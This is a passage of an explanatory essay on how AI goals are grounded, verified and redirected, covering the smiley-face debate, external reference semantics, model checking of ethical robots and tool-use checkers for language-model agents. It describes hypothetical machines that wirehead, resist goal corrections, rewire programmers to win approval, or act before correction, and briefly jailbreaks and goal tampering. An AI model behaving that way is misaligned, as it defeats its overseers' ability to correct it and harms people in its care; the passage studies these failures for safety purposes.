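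Perception ties the symbol to something outside the system. If the robot has a microphone, it can add `distressed(Ann)` to its knowledge base when it hears crying. *Truly Part of You* compares someone who has watched a beaver chew a log with someone who has only heard facts about "beavers". The watcher will recognise the next beaver whatever people call it, while the other person may not.

The essay also suggests deleting a piece of knowledge to test whether the system can recover it. A program that merely stores `Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen` can't recover that fact until somebody types it in again. A robot that has `distressed(Ann)` only because a nurse entered it fails in the same way, but a robot with a working detector will restore the proposition the next time Ann cries. A stricter test deletes the detector as well. Only a system that could learn about distress from new experience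 would pass, and it might still learn the wrong concept. If it learned to identify people who make crying noises, it would include an actor rehearsing a scene and miss anyone who grieves quietly.

Writing a good detector by hand is difficult, so designers usually train one. They show a neural network many recordings that people have labelled "distressed" or "not distressed", and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. The trained network, called a classifier, can pass `distressed(Ann)` to the knowledge base with a degree of truth of, say, 0.9. Canonical Logical AI allows such a network outside its core.

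A trained classifier is probably the most practical way to ground a word like "distressed", but it moves much of the word's meaning into weights that nobody can read. The goal store contains a familiar English word, but the training recordings and the people who labelled them determine who counts as distressed. For example, Parkinson's disease can leave a person's face almost still. If the labellers judged mainly by faces, the robot may overlook a resident with Parkinson's even when he is very unhappy. Someone could also change the goal's effect by editing a definition or replacing the classifier, without touching the goal statement.

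### When the model of the world changes

A symbol with the right meaning can lose it as the system learns. Writers on AI safety call one form of this the ontology identification problem. An ontology here is the set of basic kinds of thing in a model of the world. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is useful as an example because, unlike happiness, it seems to need no moral philosophy to define.

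Suppose the designers give the machine a model in which matter consists of atoms and each atom belongs to an element. They define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms, and the evaluation function counts those atoms. The machine then does some experiments and arrives at a model that makes better predictions. The basic items in the new model are protons, neutrons and electrons, so it has no basic item called `carbon`.

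The goal statement is unchanged, but the evaluation function finds no carbon in the futures that the new model predicts. Every plan scores zero, so the machine has no basis for choosing among them. It might instead keep the old model for scoring, but it would then aim at diamonds as represented in a model that it no longer uses for anything else.

The obvious repair is a bridging rule, which translates the old term into the new model. The rule could count any nucleus with six protons as carbon, as a chemist would. But a rule that required six protons and six neutrons would also match about 99 per cent of the carbon the machine had observed, excluding only the heavier forms. The machine's observations can't settle which rule to use, because both describe the same atoms correctly. The choice depends on what the designers wanted, though it hardly matters here because they would get diamonds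 under either rule.

The choice matters much more for "distress", which has no agreed scientific successor. The care robot may begin with a model in which a person is either distressed or not. Later it may learn that stress hormones, heart rate, tears and self-reports don't always occur together. Suppose Ann is sobbing at a film she loves, with her heart racing, while Ben sits calmly and says that he has nothing to live for. The robot would go to Ann if its bridging rule were based on bodily signs, and to Ben if the rule were based on self-reports. The two rules may have agreed in almost every case the robot had seen, because people in tears usually say that they are upset.

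"Person" raises a similar difficulty. The robot might start with a model that matches each name on the residents' list to one living body, then build a more predictive model in which people differ by degrees in memory, awareness and responsiveness. If a bridging rule then defines a `person` as anyone above a threshold on those scales, a resident with advanced dementia may fall below it, and the goal will no longer cover her. This is a case of representation drift, which can change what a system does even if its written goal stays the same.

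### A machine that values smiles

The best-known argument about grounding a humane goal in a classifier began in 2001, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines an innate love of all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines learned into more capable ones, whose learning would be reinforced positively when people were happy and negatively when they were not.

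Yudkowsky criticised this proposal with a thought experiment about a machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and it certainly wouldn't mistake a molecular smiley for a face.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that a more powerful network wouldn't remove the problem. Many rules can fit the same training examples, and training doesn't guarantee the one the programmers intend. A young machine can't make molecular smileys, so nobody labels one "not a smile". Once it can make them, an enormous number of tiny smiles outweighs the programmers' frowns. He also thought that Hibbard was picturing a machine that could look over its code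 and reject a silly result. He objected that "The AI *is* the code", with no separate reader to review it.

Later work on image classifiers supports part of this. Researchers searching for images that maximise a network's confidence have found some that look like noise to people but that the network labels as a familiar object with near certainty. Even networks that are accurate on ordinary photographs can make such errors. A planner that tries to raise a classifier's score also searches for extreme cases, so it may find errors that would rarely turn up by chance.

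A separate difficulty remains even if the classifier never makes a mistake. In a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky supposed that the designers had excluded the molecular smileys and the tiny smiling dolls. The machine would then fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as it could. A better face classifier can't correct this, because a smile is only a sign of what Hibbard wanted.

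In a 2004 paper, Hibbard had already replaced the fixed recogniser with one that would keep learning, with reinforcement from the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, added that the machine should look for long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. It would count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people, and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Another participant, Robin Lee Powell, objected that such a machine could simply switch on everyone's pleasure centres. Hibbard answered that most people don't regard someone in that state as satisfied with life, and the machine would share their judgement. People recognise satisfaction in things like friendship, meaningful work and good conversation.

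Hibbard's newer proposal is a considerable improvement on smiles and draws on much broader evidence. But it still needs the machine's judgement to agree with ours in situations no one has seen yet, including those the machine creates. Continual relearning helps only if the people the machine learns from remain independent of it. If the machine could alter their tastes, or began to count smiling dolls as people, their agreement would reinforce the mistake. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two proposals, but that seems too harsh, because a recogniser that keeps consulting people can correct some errors that a fixed one would keep.

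Yudkowsky's argument requires the machine to follow the classifier's output even when the rest of its knowledge contradicts it. A system that can redesign matter presumably knows that a molecular smiley isn't a happy person. A later dispute centred on whether that knowledge would affect its goal.

### Would an intelligent system notice the mistake?

Loosemore argued in 2014 that it would. He asked how the machine with the dopamine drip would respond when its programmers objected to the plan. His argument goes roughly like this:

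- The machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract symbols don't always have a clear application, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long searches short.
- The programmers tell it that the plan conflicts with their intentions and results from a design error.
- To carry on regardless, the machine must treat its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this attitude the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
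- The machine can't coherently accept that doctrine while knowing that it is fallible.

He concluded that the familiar disaster stories describe an incoherent machine, which would discover the contradiction and modify itself.

Loosemore also discussed checking code, a separate part of the program that compares the machine's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea but worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine meant to check before acting would operate on the programmers before asking them. The answer depends on how the designer writes the check. If every plan has to pass it, including one to rewire the programmers, the machine can't skip it for efficiency. But if the programmers' approval is only another quantity to maximise, Yudkowsky's worry is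 justified.

Critics of the argument deny that the machine contradicts itself. Suppose that the care robot contains these two statements:

`Bel(robot, intended(makers, not sedated(Ann)))`

`want(not distressed(Ann))`

The robot's goal is that Ann should not be distressed, and this does not conflict with its belief that its makers never intended it to sedate her. The robot can doubt all its beliefs and accept every correction about what its makers meant, yet still choose sedation, because no rule connects their intention with its goal. Similarly, a call centre worker may know that her manager wants customers' problems solved, but if her pay depends on the number of calls, she may hurry people off the phone.

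The designers can't solve this problem by telling the machine to adopt their real intentions once it is clever enough to understand them. They have to write that instruction into an early version, which may not understand it yet. They also have to supply a test for what counts as their real intentions, and a flaw in that test can persist in the more capable version.

People who side with Loosemore find the supposed design strange because the robot would have one concept of distress that it updates and uses in conversation, and another, permanently out of date, that it uses to choose actions. If the planner looks up `distressed` in the same knowledge base as everything else, what the robot learns about distress will also apply to the goal.

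The dispute therefore depends on whether and how the goal store is connected to updated knowledge. Loosemore's conclusion holds only if the system's design lets knowledge of its makers' intentions show that the goal itself is mistaken. General intelligence and awareness of one's own errors don't guarantee such a design. The disaster his critics describe requires a goal whose meaning is fixed, or at least isn't corrected by updated knowledge. Hibbard's 2001 proposal fits this description because it hard-wires the result of earlier learning. A symbolic system that uses the same definitions for beliefs and goals fits it less well.

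But sharing definitions isn't enough to make Loosemore right. The concept that best helps the robot predict people may differ from the one its makers had in mind. A robot that discovers how well stress hormones predict behaviour might redefine `distressed` in terms of them and go to Ann at her film instead of to Ben. The goal store would have access to the latest knowledge, but the robot would still pursue the wrong goal. To prevent this, the designer has to make the robot correct its definition against the intended meaning.

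### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had proposed a way to do that, which he called external reference semantics. The basic idea is that the goal statement in the machine is a hypothesis about what the designers were trying to describe, and may be wrong. He used "Friendliness" for behaviour that benefits people and doesn't harm them, and in one example he gave the machine's concept of it the unhelpful name `G0025`. The machine could understand its goal in three ways:

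1. Achieve whatever concept `G0025` contains.
2. Achieve this description: fulfil requests, don't violate people's wishes, and so on.
3. Achieve the thing outside the machine that this description approximates.

If the goal is whatever `G0025` contains, the machine can replace the contents with something easier to achieve. A care robot could put "the battery is charged" there and succeed by plugging itself in. Yudkowsky called this wireheading, after the idea of stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly.

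If the goal is the description itself, swapping the contents no longer helps, but the machine also has a reason to resist corrections. Suppose it has three top-level goals and the programmers want to remove one. It predicts that its future self will pursue all three if it refuses and only two if it agrees, so refusing is better by its present standards.

If the description refers to something outside itself, it can be inaccurate, and a correction is useful information. Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that can edit its own concepts. It can change the colour stored under "sky" from blue to green, but that doesn't change the sky. Similarly, editing the description of Friendliness doesn't change what the designers were trying to describe.

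The machine next needs a way to learn about this target. In the simplest version, it treats what the programmers say as evidence. Yudkowsky gives an example in which the machine thinks an action is 90 per cent likely to be Friendly. It also expects the programmers to approve of most Friendly actions, to object to most unfriendly ones, and sometimes to say nothing. Out of 100,000 imagined cases, the numbers are:

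| | Programmers approve | Programmers object | Programmers say nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| Action is unfriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

The programmers approve in 72,100 cases, and the action is Friendly in 72,000 of them, so their approval raises the machine's confidence that the action is Friendly from 90 to 99.86 per cent. A single objection outweighs the machine's initial confidence, raising the chance that the action is unfriendly from 10 to 99.9 per cent.

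When it plans, the machine combines its uncertainty about the world with its uncertainty about the goal. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of matching the description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent chance of achieving Friendliness. This calculation assumes the two chances are independent and ignores the possibility of achieving Friendliness by luck.

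In most decisions the extra doubt makes no difference, because it lowers the score of every plan by the same proportion. It matters when a plan affects how much the machine can still learn. Suppose the care robot can't tell whether its makers would want it to sit with Ann or leave her in peace. Using Yudkowsky's illustrative figures, it has a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it guesses and a 90 per cent chance if it asks. If the right choice is worth 10 points, the wrong one nothing, and asking loses 1 point, guessing is worth 5 and asking 8. The robot asks because its goal is uncertain, so it doesn't need a separate rule about obeying its makers.

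This method supplies the connection that Loosemore's argument lacked. When the robot learns that its makers never intended sedation, it assigns a lower probability to any description that recommends sedation, which affects its choice. The method also helps the diamond machine somewhat. When its model of physics changes, the machine can treat "carbon atoms" as an old description and ask its designers which bridging rule they want.

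### Where the remedy can fail

Yudkowsky illustrated several failures with imaginary conversations. In each one, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI's first idea is to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. One version of the AI has a higher goal of satisfying the programmer with its goal system. His satisfaction is supposed to be a signal for correcting the AI's other goals, but the AI pursues it as a goal in itself. When he objects to the copies, it offers to rewire his brain so that he will be completely satisfied.

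A machine with carefully calculated probabilities could fail in the same way. If the numbers attached to its goals simply rise or fall when someone types a comment, the machine may pursue the comments instead of the goals. As Yudkowsky put it, calling such a number a "probability" doesn't make it one. A care robot with this fault might pester a nurse until she pressed the "well done" button.

Another of Yudkowsky's AIs accepts the correction immediately, then apologises because it has already transformed the Midwest. An AI that is open to correction may still act before anyone can correct it. Yudkowsky's improved version has rules against risky actions and has practised on similar cases, so it weighs a ten-second delay against the harm of a mistake and asks before acting.

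At first, the machine believes its programmers because they have told it that their statements are reliable. Yudkowsky accepted that this is circular, but thought it harmless as long as the programmers really are reliable. The circularity does limit how far the machine can trust them. If it learns from other sources that there is a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers overrate everything they say, no statement of theirs can raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent. A deliberate lie could do far more damage, because the programmers also supplied the machine's methods for checking for lies.

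Silence can also mislead the machine. In the table, silence raises its confidence from 90 to 95.24 per cent because the programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions than on good ones. That is reasonable if they are watching. But if a robot applied the same figures on a night shift while everyone was asleep, it would treat the absence of complaints as mild approval.

The machine also has to recognise who its programmers are and what counts as a statement from them, so the symbols `programmer` and `says` need grounding too. If a forged message or a change of model leads the machine to accept statements from the wrong source, it will learn the wrong goal even if it follows the procedure correctly. External reference semantics can therefore improve the grounding of `distressed` once some other symbols already have their intended meanings.

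Yudkowsky offered the scheme as a design, with worked examples but no experiments. By 2006 he had told Hibbard that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and had called it a legitimate example of what not to do, although he didn't single out external reference semantics. The reasoning about evidence is still sound, but it leaves the harder problem of building a machine for which the programmers' words are evidence about something else.

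### Can a learning system change what its rules mean?

In the position paper *Not a Stochastic Parrot, but Heterogeneous Rationality*, Lin, Xu and Li (2025) argue that rules written in symbols can't constrain a learning system, because the system can give the symbols new meanings. It would then obey the wording of a rule without doing what the rule was for. They call the difficulty of keeping a symbol attached to its meaning the "stickiness problem", and argue that grounding the symbol correctly at the start doesn't solve it.

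They start from the fact that meaning depends on context. For example, "1.11 > 1.9" is true of software versions, because 1.11 comes after 1.9, but false of decimal numbers, although the paper mistakenly calls it true of both. They argue that similar bodies, social life and unpleasant consequences such as shame help keep meanings stable among humans. An AI lacks these influences and may form quite different concepts while still talking fluently to us.

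Their most memorable example comes from a school lesson in China about a Soviet army dog that was sent back to its motherland. A classmate asked why it had gone to China. The children's textbooks had always used "motherland" to refer to China, so the classmate's mistaken definition had worked until then. The story illustrates the risk of limited training examples, but it doesn't support the claim that the problem lies in stickiness rather than grounding. The child had learned the wrong meaning, rather than giving a new meaning to a word he had understood, and an unusual case exposed the mistake. A molecular smiley might expose a fault in Hibbard's recogniser in much the same way.

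Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its rules, are more relevant. They often place a forbidden request in a new context, such as a story. Lin and colleagues interpret them as changes in what counts as reasonable within that context. This is plausible for a language model, which has no fixed procedure for applying its written instructions. But a separate planner would not necessarily reinterpret a condition in its goal store because a request was placed in a new context.

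According to a footnote, the paper's claim is mainly about "black-box" AI that can learn new meanings, as distinct from traditional formal systems. A purely symbolic program with fixed definitions and no learned parts is therefore largely outside its scope. The paper gives reasons to think that meanings in a learning system can shift, but its main text reports no experiment, and it has not been peer reviewed. Proving that rules can never constrain such a system would also require showing that designers can't detect or prevent the shifts that matter.

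The warning does apply to a mixed system, in which fixed rules depend on a network that keeps learning. For example, under one rule the care robot may reduce Ann's awareness only if she consents, and a network detects consent. Suppose the network learns from the robot's own shifts, and residents who say nothing when offered a sedative rarely complain afterwards. The network may gradually come to treat silence as consent. The rule would then permit sedating Ann when she says nothing, although nobody had changed the rule and the robot did not intend to evade it. The designer could freeze the network, but then it couldn't learn that one resident refuses by turning her head away. Letting it keep learning while sending doubtful cases to a nurse would avoid that problem, provided the network could tell which cases were doubtful.

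## What can be checked when a goal is explicit?

The words in a goal statement can mislead, but an engineer can at least find the statement, read it and ask whether it is right. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, gave the control program of an unmanned aircraft a short list of ethical concerns with ranks. In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The list for this situation, with the most serious concern first, is:

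- do not collide with manned aircraft (4)
- do not collide with people (3)
- do not collide with airport hardware (2)
- do not damage own aircraft (1)

A planner proposes three routes for an aircraft. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and hitting the runway lights. Turning right risks damaging it and hitting a staff member, and going straight risks hitting a manned aircraft. The program turns left because the worst outcome it risks there is hitting the lights. A pilot or a regulator can follow that reasoning without knowing how to program, and can dispute it, perhaps by asking why a manned aircraft should rank above a person on foot.

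### Comparing versions and tracing decisions

A short list also makes two versions of a goal easy to compare. The program listing in the same paper gives the runway ranks in the opposite order, with 4 for damaging the aircraft and 1 for hitting a manned one. Under the paper's rule for comparing routes, those ranks would send the aircraft straight on. The researchers report that it turned left, so the reversed order is presumably a mistake, which a reader can find by comparing two columns of four numbers. Retraining a neural network may change billions of weights, and an engineer couldn't tell from a list of those changes which priorities had changed.

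A written rule also lets people trace a decision back to its source. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, tried this with two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. The other had an "ethical layer" that simulated the likely results of each task before the robot carried it out. The layer compared these results using Asimov's three laws, which the researchers chose because they are familiar, not because they are adequate. A recorder, the "ethical black box", logged the robot's beliefs, the options, their scores and the rule that decided between them.

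In one trial, the stand-in human walked towards a dangerous object. The robot considered five destinations: the dangerous object, a safe object, and three points where it might intercept the human. According to the log, three of the five would have let the human get too close to danger, so the first law ruled them out. The other two were interception points, and the robot followed the third law by choosing the one that kept it further from danger itself. Anyone who objected to the choice would know which rule or prediction to examine. The paper demonstrates the logging well, but it describes only one trial for each situation, so it gives little idea of how often the robot succeeds.

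A log shows why the robot made a decision it has already made. Before putting a robot among people, its designers also want to know whether it could ever make a certain kind of bad choice.

### How model checking works

Model checking searches every case that a model of the program allows, while ordinary testing runs the program on only some cases. The aircraft program suits model checking because it is a belief-desire-intention agent, a kind of program that stores its beliefs, goals and plans as separate symbolic statements.

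In another of the aircraft scenarios, an intruder approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming, so the agent asks a planner for alternatives:

| Plan | Concerns it would violate, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | the rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | avoid colliding with aircraft (4) |
| Make an emergency landing | stay above 500 feet (2), avoid objects on the ground (3), avoid colliding with aircraft (4) |

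The first step is to model the agent as a set of states and the possible moves between them. A state includes the plans the agent has tried and its belief about whether the intruder is still there. After the agent turns left, the intruder may go away or follow, so the model contains both outcomes.

Next, someone writes the property to check. Here it is that the agent never picks a plan that breaks a more serious rule when a milder option is available. Temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, can express this as one statement for each concern. In simplified notation, the statement for rank 3 is:

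`always(if chosenPlanBreaks(3), then everyUntriedPlanBreaks(3 or 4))`

The agent chooses a plan that violates a rank 3 concern only when every plan it has not yet tried violates a concern at least as serious.

The model checker then starts from the initial state, follows every possible move, and tests the statement in each state it reaches. When it reaches a state it has already examined, it backs up and tries another branch. If the number of states is finite, the search eventually ends.

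If the statement holds in every reachable state, the search is a proof that the model has the property. Otherwise the checker returns a counterexample, a path to a state where the statement fails. If a programmer had written the comparison between plans backwards, for example, the checker might return a path in which the agent turns right, the intruder keeps coming, and the agent attempts an emergency landing without having tried a left turn. The programmer could then replay those steps and look for the fault.

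For the intruder scenario, the search covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds for each of four statements, all of which held. But the statements were slightly weaker than "the agent always makes the best choice". If turning left fails, the agent can return to base or make an emergency landing, and both risk a collision with an aircraft. It returns to base, which is better because the landing also breaks two other rules. The four statements would have permitted either plan, since both violate a concern of rank 4. Dennis and colleagues point out that further statements of the same type can rule out the landing. The meaning of "formally verified" therefore depends on which property the designers proved.

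Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, presented a fuller framework and verified that their agent chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical one available. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe one of the tests from this project, in which an aircraft has to make an emergency landing. The possible sites are a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty road and an empty field. The model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft used the road only when the empty field was unavailable. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the system compared plans in this way only in exceptional circumstances, and its normal operation was assumed to be ethical.

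### Proving things about a rescuing robot

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies the method to a robot that tries to stop people falling into a hole. Its "consequence engine" simulates each possible action and discards those worse for humans, then those worse for the robot. The robot may bump into a person if that prevents a fall, because the engine ranks a fall as worse than a collision.

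The researchers placed a simulated robot and two simulated humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its target. It couldn't prove that no human ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. The researchers did prove the narrower property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen in.

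A second tool calculated the probability that each human would fall, which was zero for the first and about 72 per cent for the second. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, where the hole blocked its way to the second human. The robot satisfied the narrower property even though the second human usually fell. The engine looked only one action ahead, so it didn't avoid positions from which the robot couldn't help.

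Dennis and colleagues checked the engine apart from the grid by giving it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. The model checker proved that the engine never selects an action that puts a human in the hole unless every other action does too.

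Bremner and colleagues used a similar method on the decision module of their humanoid robot. They wrote one property for each of Asimov's laws. The property for the second law, for instance, required that the robot pick a task that takes it further from where a human told it to go only if the alternative would put the human in more danger. With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and the three checks took 43, 48 and 52 seconds. With three tasks, the search was still running after a week, and the researchers stopped it.

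They also tried to prove that the robot eventually chooses some task. The properties based on Asimov's laws can't detect a robot that never chooses, because it makes no bad choices. The checker soon found a counterexample. It had supplied every conceivable combination of comparison results, including circular ones in which the first task beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. No task is best in that case, so the program selects none.

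Physical distances can't produce such a circle, so the researchers added the assumption that comparisons are consistent. All the checks then succeeded. The model for three tasks had 1,708,076 states, over 1,400 times as many as the model for two, and each of the three checks based on Asimov's laws took 64 to 77 hours. That is manageable for three tasks, but given this growth, an exhaustive search would probably be impractical for a robot with dozens of options.

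Verification also influenced the design. An earlier version of the robot added its measurements into a single score. Bremner and colleagues replaced this with a strict order of priority, because arbitrary numbers can make the number of states enormous or infinite. But a strict order can't express some sensible trade-offs. Dennis and colleagues describe a robot that moves slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction. Many people would accept this, but a rule that always puts humans first forbids it. A designer who prefers weights, such as the weight on another person's good in the care robot, may have to settle for a less complete proof.

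Even so, the prospect of such proofs is a strong reason to write goals down. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that symbolic components make a system's high-level decisions so that engineers can verify its choices. Dennis and Fisher add that existing methods work even when a system learns its rules from data, as long as it then stores them as symbols. They think full verification may not currently be possible for a system that learns ethical behaviour without producing explicit rules, though such a system can still be tested.

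### Checking the actions of language-model agents

Most AI agents now rely on a language model, which can look up records, send messages or make purchases by calling software tools. The model's aims remain in its weights, but engineers can write separate rules and check the model's proposed actions against them.

*Soteria* (2026) checks a language model's plan before any of it runs. Each tool has a condition that must be true before the agent uses it and a description of what will be true afterwards. Suppose a plan fetches a reservation, works out how many hours remain, and then cancels the reservation. The verifier checks that the guarantees from the first two calls satisfy the condition for cancelling. It also checks that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it complies with the policy. This is close to the earlier work on robots, except that a language model writes the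 plan.

Rules are often first written in ordinary prose, and a program can introduce errors when it converts them into an enforceable form. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into rules that permit or block tool calls, then checks the rules without a solver by comparing them with the tools' published descriptions. It found eight cases in an airline policy, and one in a retail policy, where a rule depended on information that the tool didn't accept. Without repair, each of these would have blocked the action permanently. After repairs and the removal of duplicates and doubtful candidates, 10 rules remained in one domain and 5 in the other. One type of repair substitutes a broader condition, which makes the system more likely to refuse an action that the policy allows.

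*MANTRA* (2026) creates tests of whether agents comply with rules and checks those tests with Z3, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical formulas true together. Z3 does not check the agent's live actions. *MANTRA* translates each test and a model of the tools into formulas covering a fixed number of steps. If the test and the model conflict, Z3 returns a sequence of steps that shows the conflict, much like a counterexample in model checking. Z3 would miss a conflict that needs more steps than the limit.

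A checker that applies fixed rules gives the same answer for the same facts, which language models don't always do. But as *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "determinism is not the same as correctness". The paper's system screens tool use with logical rules, which the paper describes as an executable policy, not as proof that the policy is complete. The paper recommends scenarios written by independent people, as well as mutation tests, in which engineers deliberately alter a rule to see whether their tests detect the change.

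To judge such a system, a buyer would need to know how often it permits actions the original policy forbids and how often it blocks actions the policy allows. Checking agreement with the translated rules isn't enough, because a solver that never makes a logical mistake will still enforce a mistranslated rule every time. These checks cover only what the agent does through its tools. They don't establish that the language model has a humane goal, or that it will propose helping when no rule requires it.

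### What a proof leaves out

Bremner and colleagues accepted that no one can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world. They claimed instead that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons", though this depends on whether the designers wrote down the right reasons.

Dennis and Fisher discovered how easily this can go wrong when they helped build a smart home that was supposed to evacuate people from a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights on to see their way out, but this counted as using a bad effect to achieve a good one, so the house did not evacuate anyone.

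Turning on the lights and evacuating had a total value of +9, but that made no difference because the ban on bad means is a separate condition. Every line of the model looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people asked to approve it would have missed the problem. A proof that the program applied the principle correctly would still have succeeded. A test of a specific expectation, such as "the house always evacuates people if there is a fire", exposes the mistake. The designers couldn't agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further result of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect rather than a means of escape.

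Verification could miss the reversed runway ranks in the same way. If an engineer copies the order of seriousness from the faulty list into the property being checked, the program will match the property and the proof will succeed. Someone needs to write down what the aircraft should do on the runway independently of that list. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating the formal properties into ordinary language so that people without mathematical training can compare them with what they wanted.

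Faulty perception is another gap in these proofs, because they mostly concern what the agent believes. If the robot on the grid fails to detect that a human is in danger, the human can fall into the hole even though the property that Dennis and colleagues proved still holds. A care robot could also overlook Ann's distress and still satisfy every proven rule about distressed people. Bremner's robots had an unusually easy task, since four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects, and the program already specified which object was dangerous.

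That robot also ignored differences between tasks that both met its numerical thresholds for safety. The proof took as given whether each task met the thresholds, so it would still hold if someone changed the threshold for human safety from 1.5 metres to 1.5 centimetres.

A proof can also rest on an unrealistic model of the world. In the grid simulation, the robot always saved at least one of the two humans and saved both about 28 per cent of the time. In the earlier experiments with physical robots, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot could reach any square in a single step. The simulated humans also moved differently from the physical robots that had stood in for humans in the earlier experiments.

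A proof applies only to the version of the program that was checked. The physical experiments used software that ranked actions by a weighted score, and the consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues verified was a new version of that software. Bremner and colleagues reduced the gap between the program verified and the program run by automatically translating the robot's actual decision rules into the form that the model checker needed, but they still recommended a tool that could check the original code directly. Such a tool already exists for some agent languages, and it checks the same program that the agent will run.

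Even then, someone may edit the program after the check. Swapping two ranks takes a few seconds, while repeating the three checks of Asimov's laws for three tasks would take almost nine days on the computer that Bremner and colleagues used. The old proof would apply only to the old program. Engineers also need a way to confirm, perhaps with a digital signature, that the program running in the machine is the one they verified.

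## What changes could redirect an explicit goal?

Engineers can use a digital signature to detect that the care robot's program has changed since they verified it, but not to predict what the robot will now do. Some changes would stop the robot from helping, which a nurse would soon notice. Others would redirect it, so that it could still recognise distress, predict what people will do and carry out plans, but would use those abilities for a different goal.

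An outside attacker could redirect an explicit goal, and so could an employee with access to the software, a manufacturer seeking extra profit, or a programmer who makes a mistake. Tampering is deliberate and unauthorised, so it doesn't include a programmer's mistakes or a manufacturer's changes to its own product, which need nobody's permission. A system might also alter its own goal as it learns, but that is a separate problem.

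### Disabling a goal and redirecting it

The care robot's weighted sum, in which w is the weight on Ann's good, shows the difference. Suppose that w is 0.4 and that the robot, besides comforting Ann or recharging, could tell her that her daughter is tired of visiting. This would lower Ann's good by 8 points without affecting the robot's own.

| Action | Own | Ann | Intact, w = 0.4 | Disabled, w = 0 | Sign of Ann's score reversed, w = 0.4 |
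|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort Ann | −1 | +4 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Recharge | +2 | −3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Make the cruel remark | 0 | −8 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The intact robot comforts Ann. With the weight at zero, it leaves to recharge, which is bad for her, but the robot has no reason to prefer actions that hurt her. With the sign reversed, it makes the cruel remark because that action hurts her most.

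Disabling one goal can still redirect the system if another goal takes over. If a robot cares about both Ann and keeping its battery charged, and its weight on Ann falls to zero, the battery goal alone determines what it chooses. If it had cared only about Ann, it would have no basis for choosing anything.

### The shell game experiment

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) made this kind of change to a real robot. They began by imagining a woman who plays a shell game against a swindler, betting on which cup hides a ball. Her robot assistant, Walter, uses X-ray vision to point out the right cup and stops her when she is about to pick a wrong one.

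The laboratory version used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Two marked positions on the floor served as buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. The correct button stood for a reward and the other for a penalty. A red robot played the human. It had no information about which button was correct and began each trial by walking towards one of them. A blue robot played the assistant and received the correct answer at the start. Overhead cameras tracked both robots.

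About once a second, the assistant's program went through a loop:

1. **Generate.** It listed five candidate actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button.
2. **Predict.** It worked out from the human's direction of movement which button she was heading for, then simulated each action to find where she and the robot would end up. The simulation assumed that she would always go where the robot pointed. It also assumed that if the two were about to come within half a metre of each other, both would stop, because both had obstacle avoidance.
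3. **Evaluate.** It gave each predicted outcome a number. If the highest and lowest numbers differed by more than 0.2, it made the robot carry out the action with the highest.

The number came from this formula:

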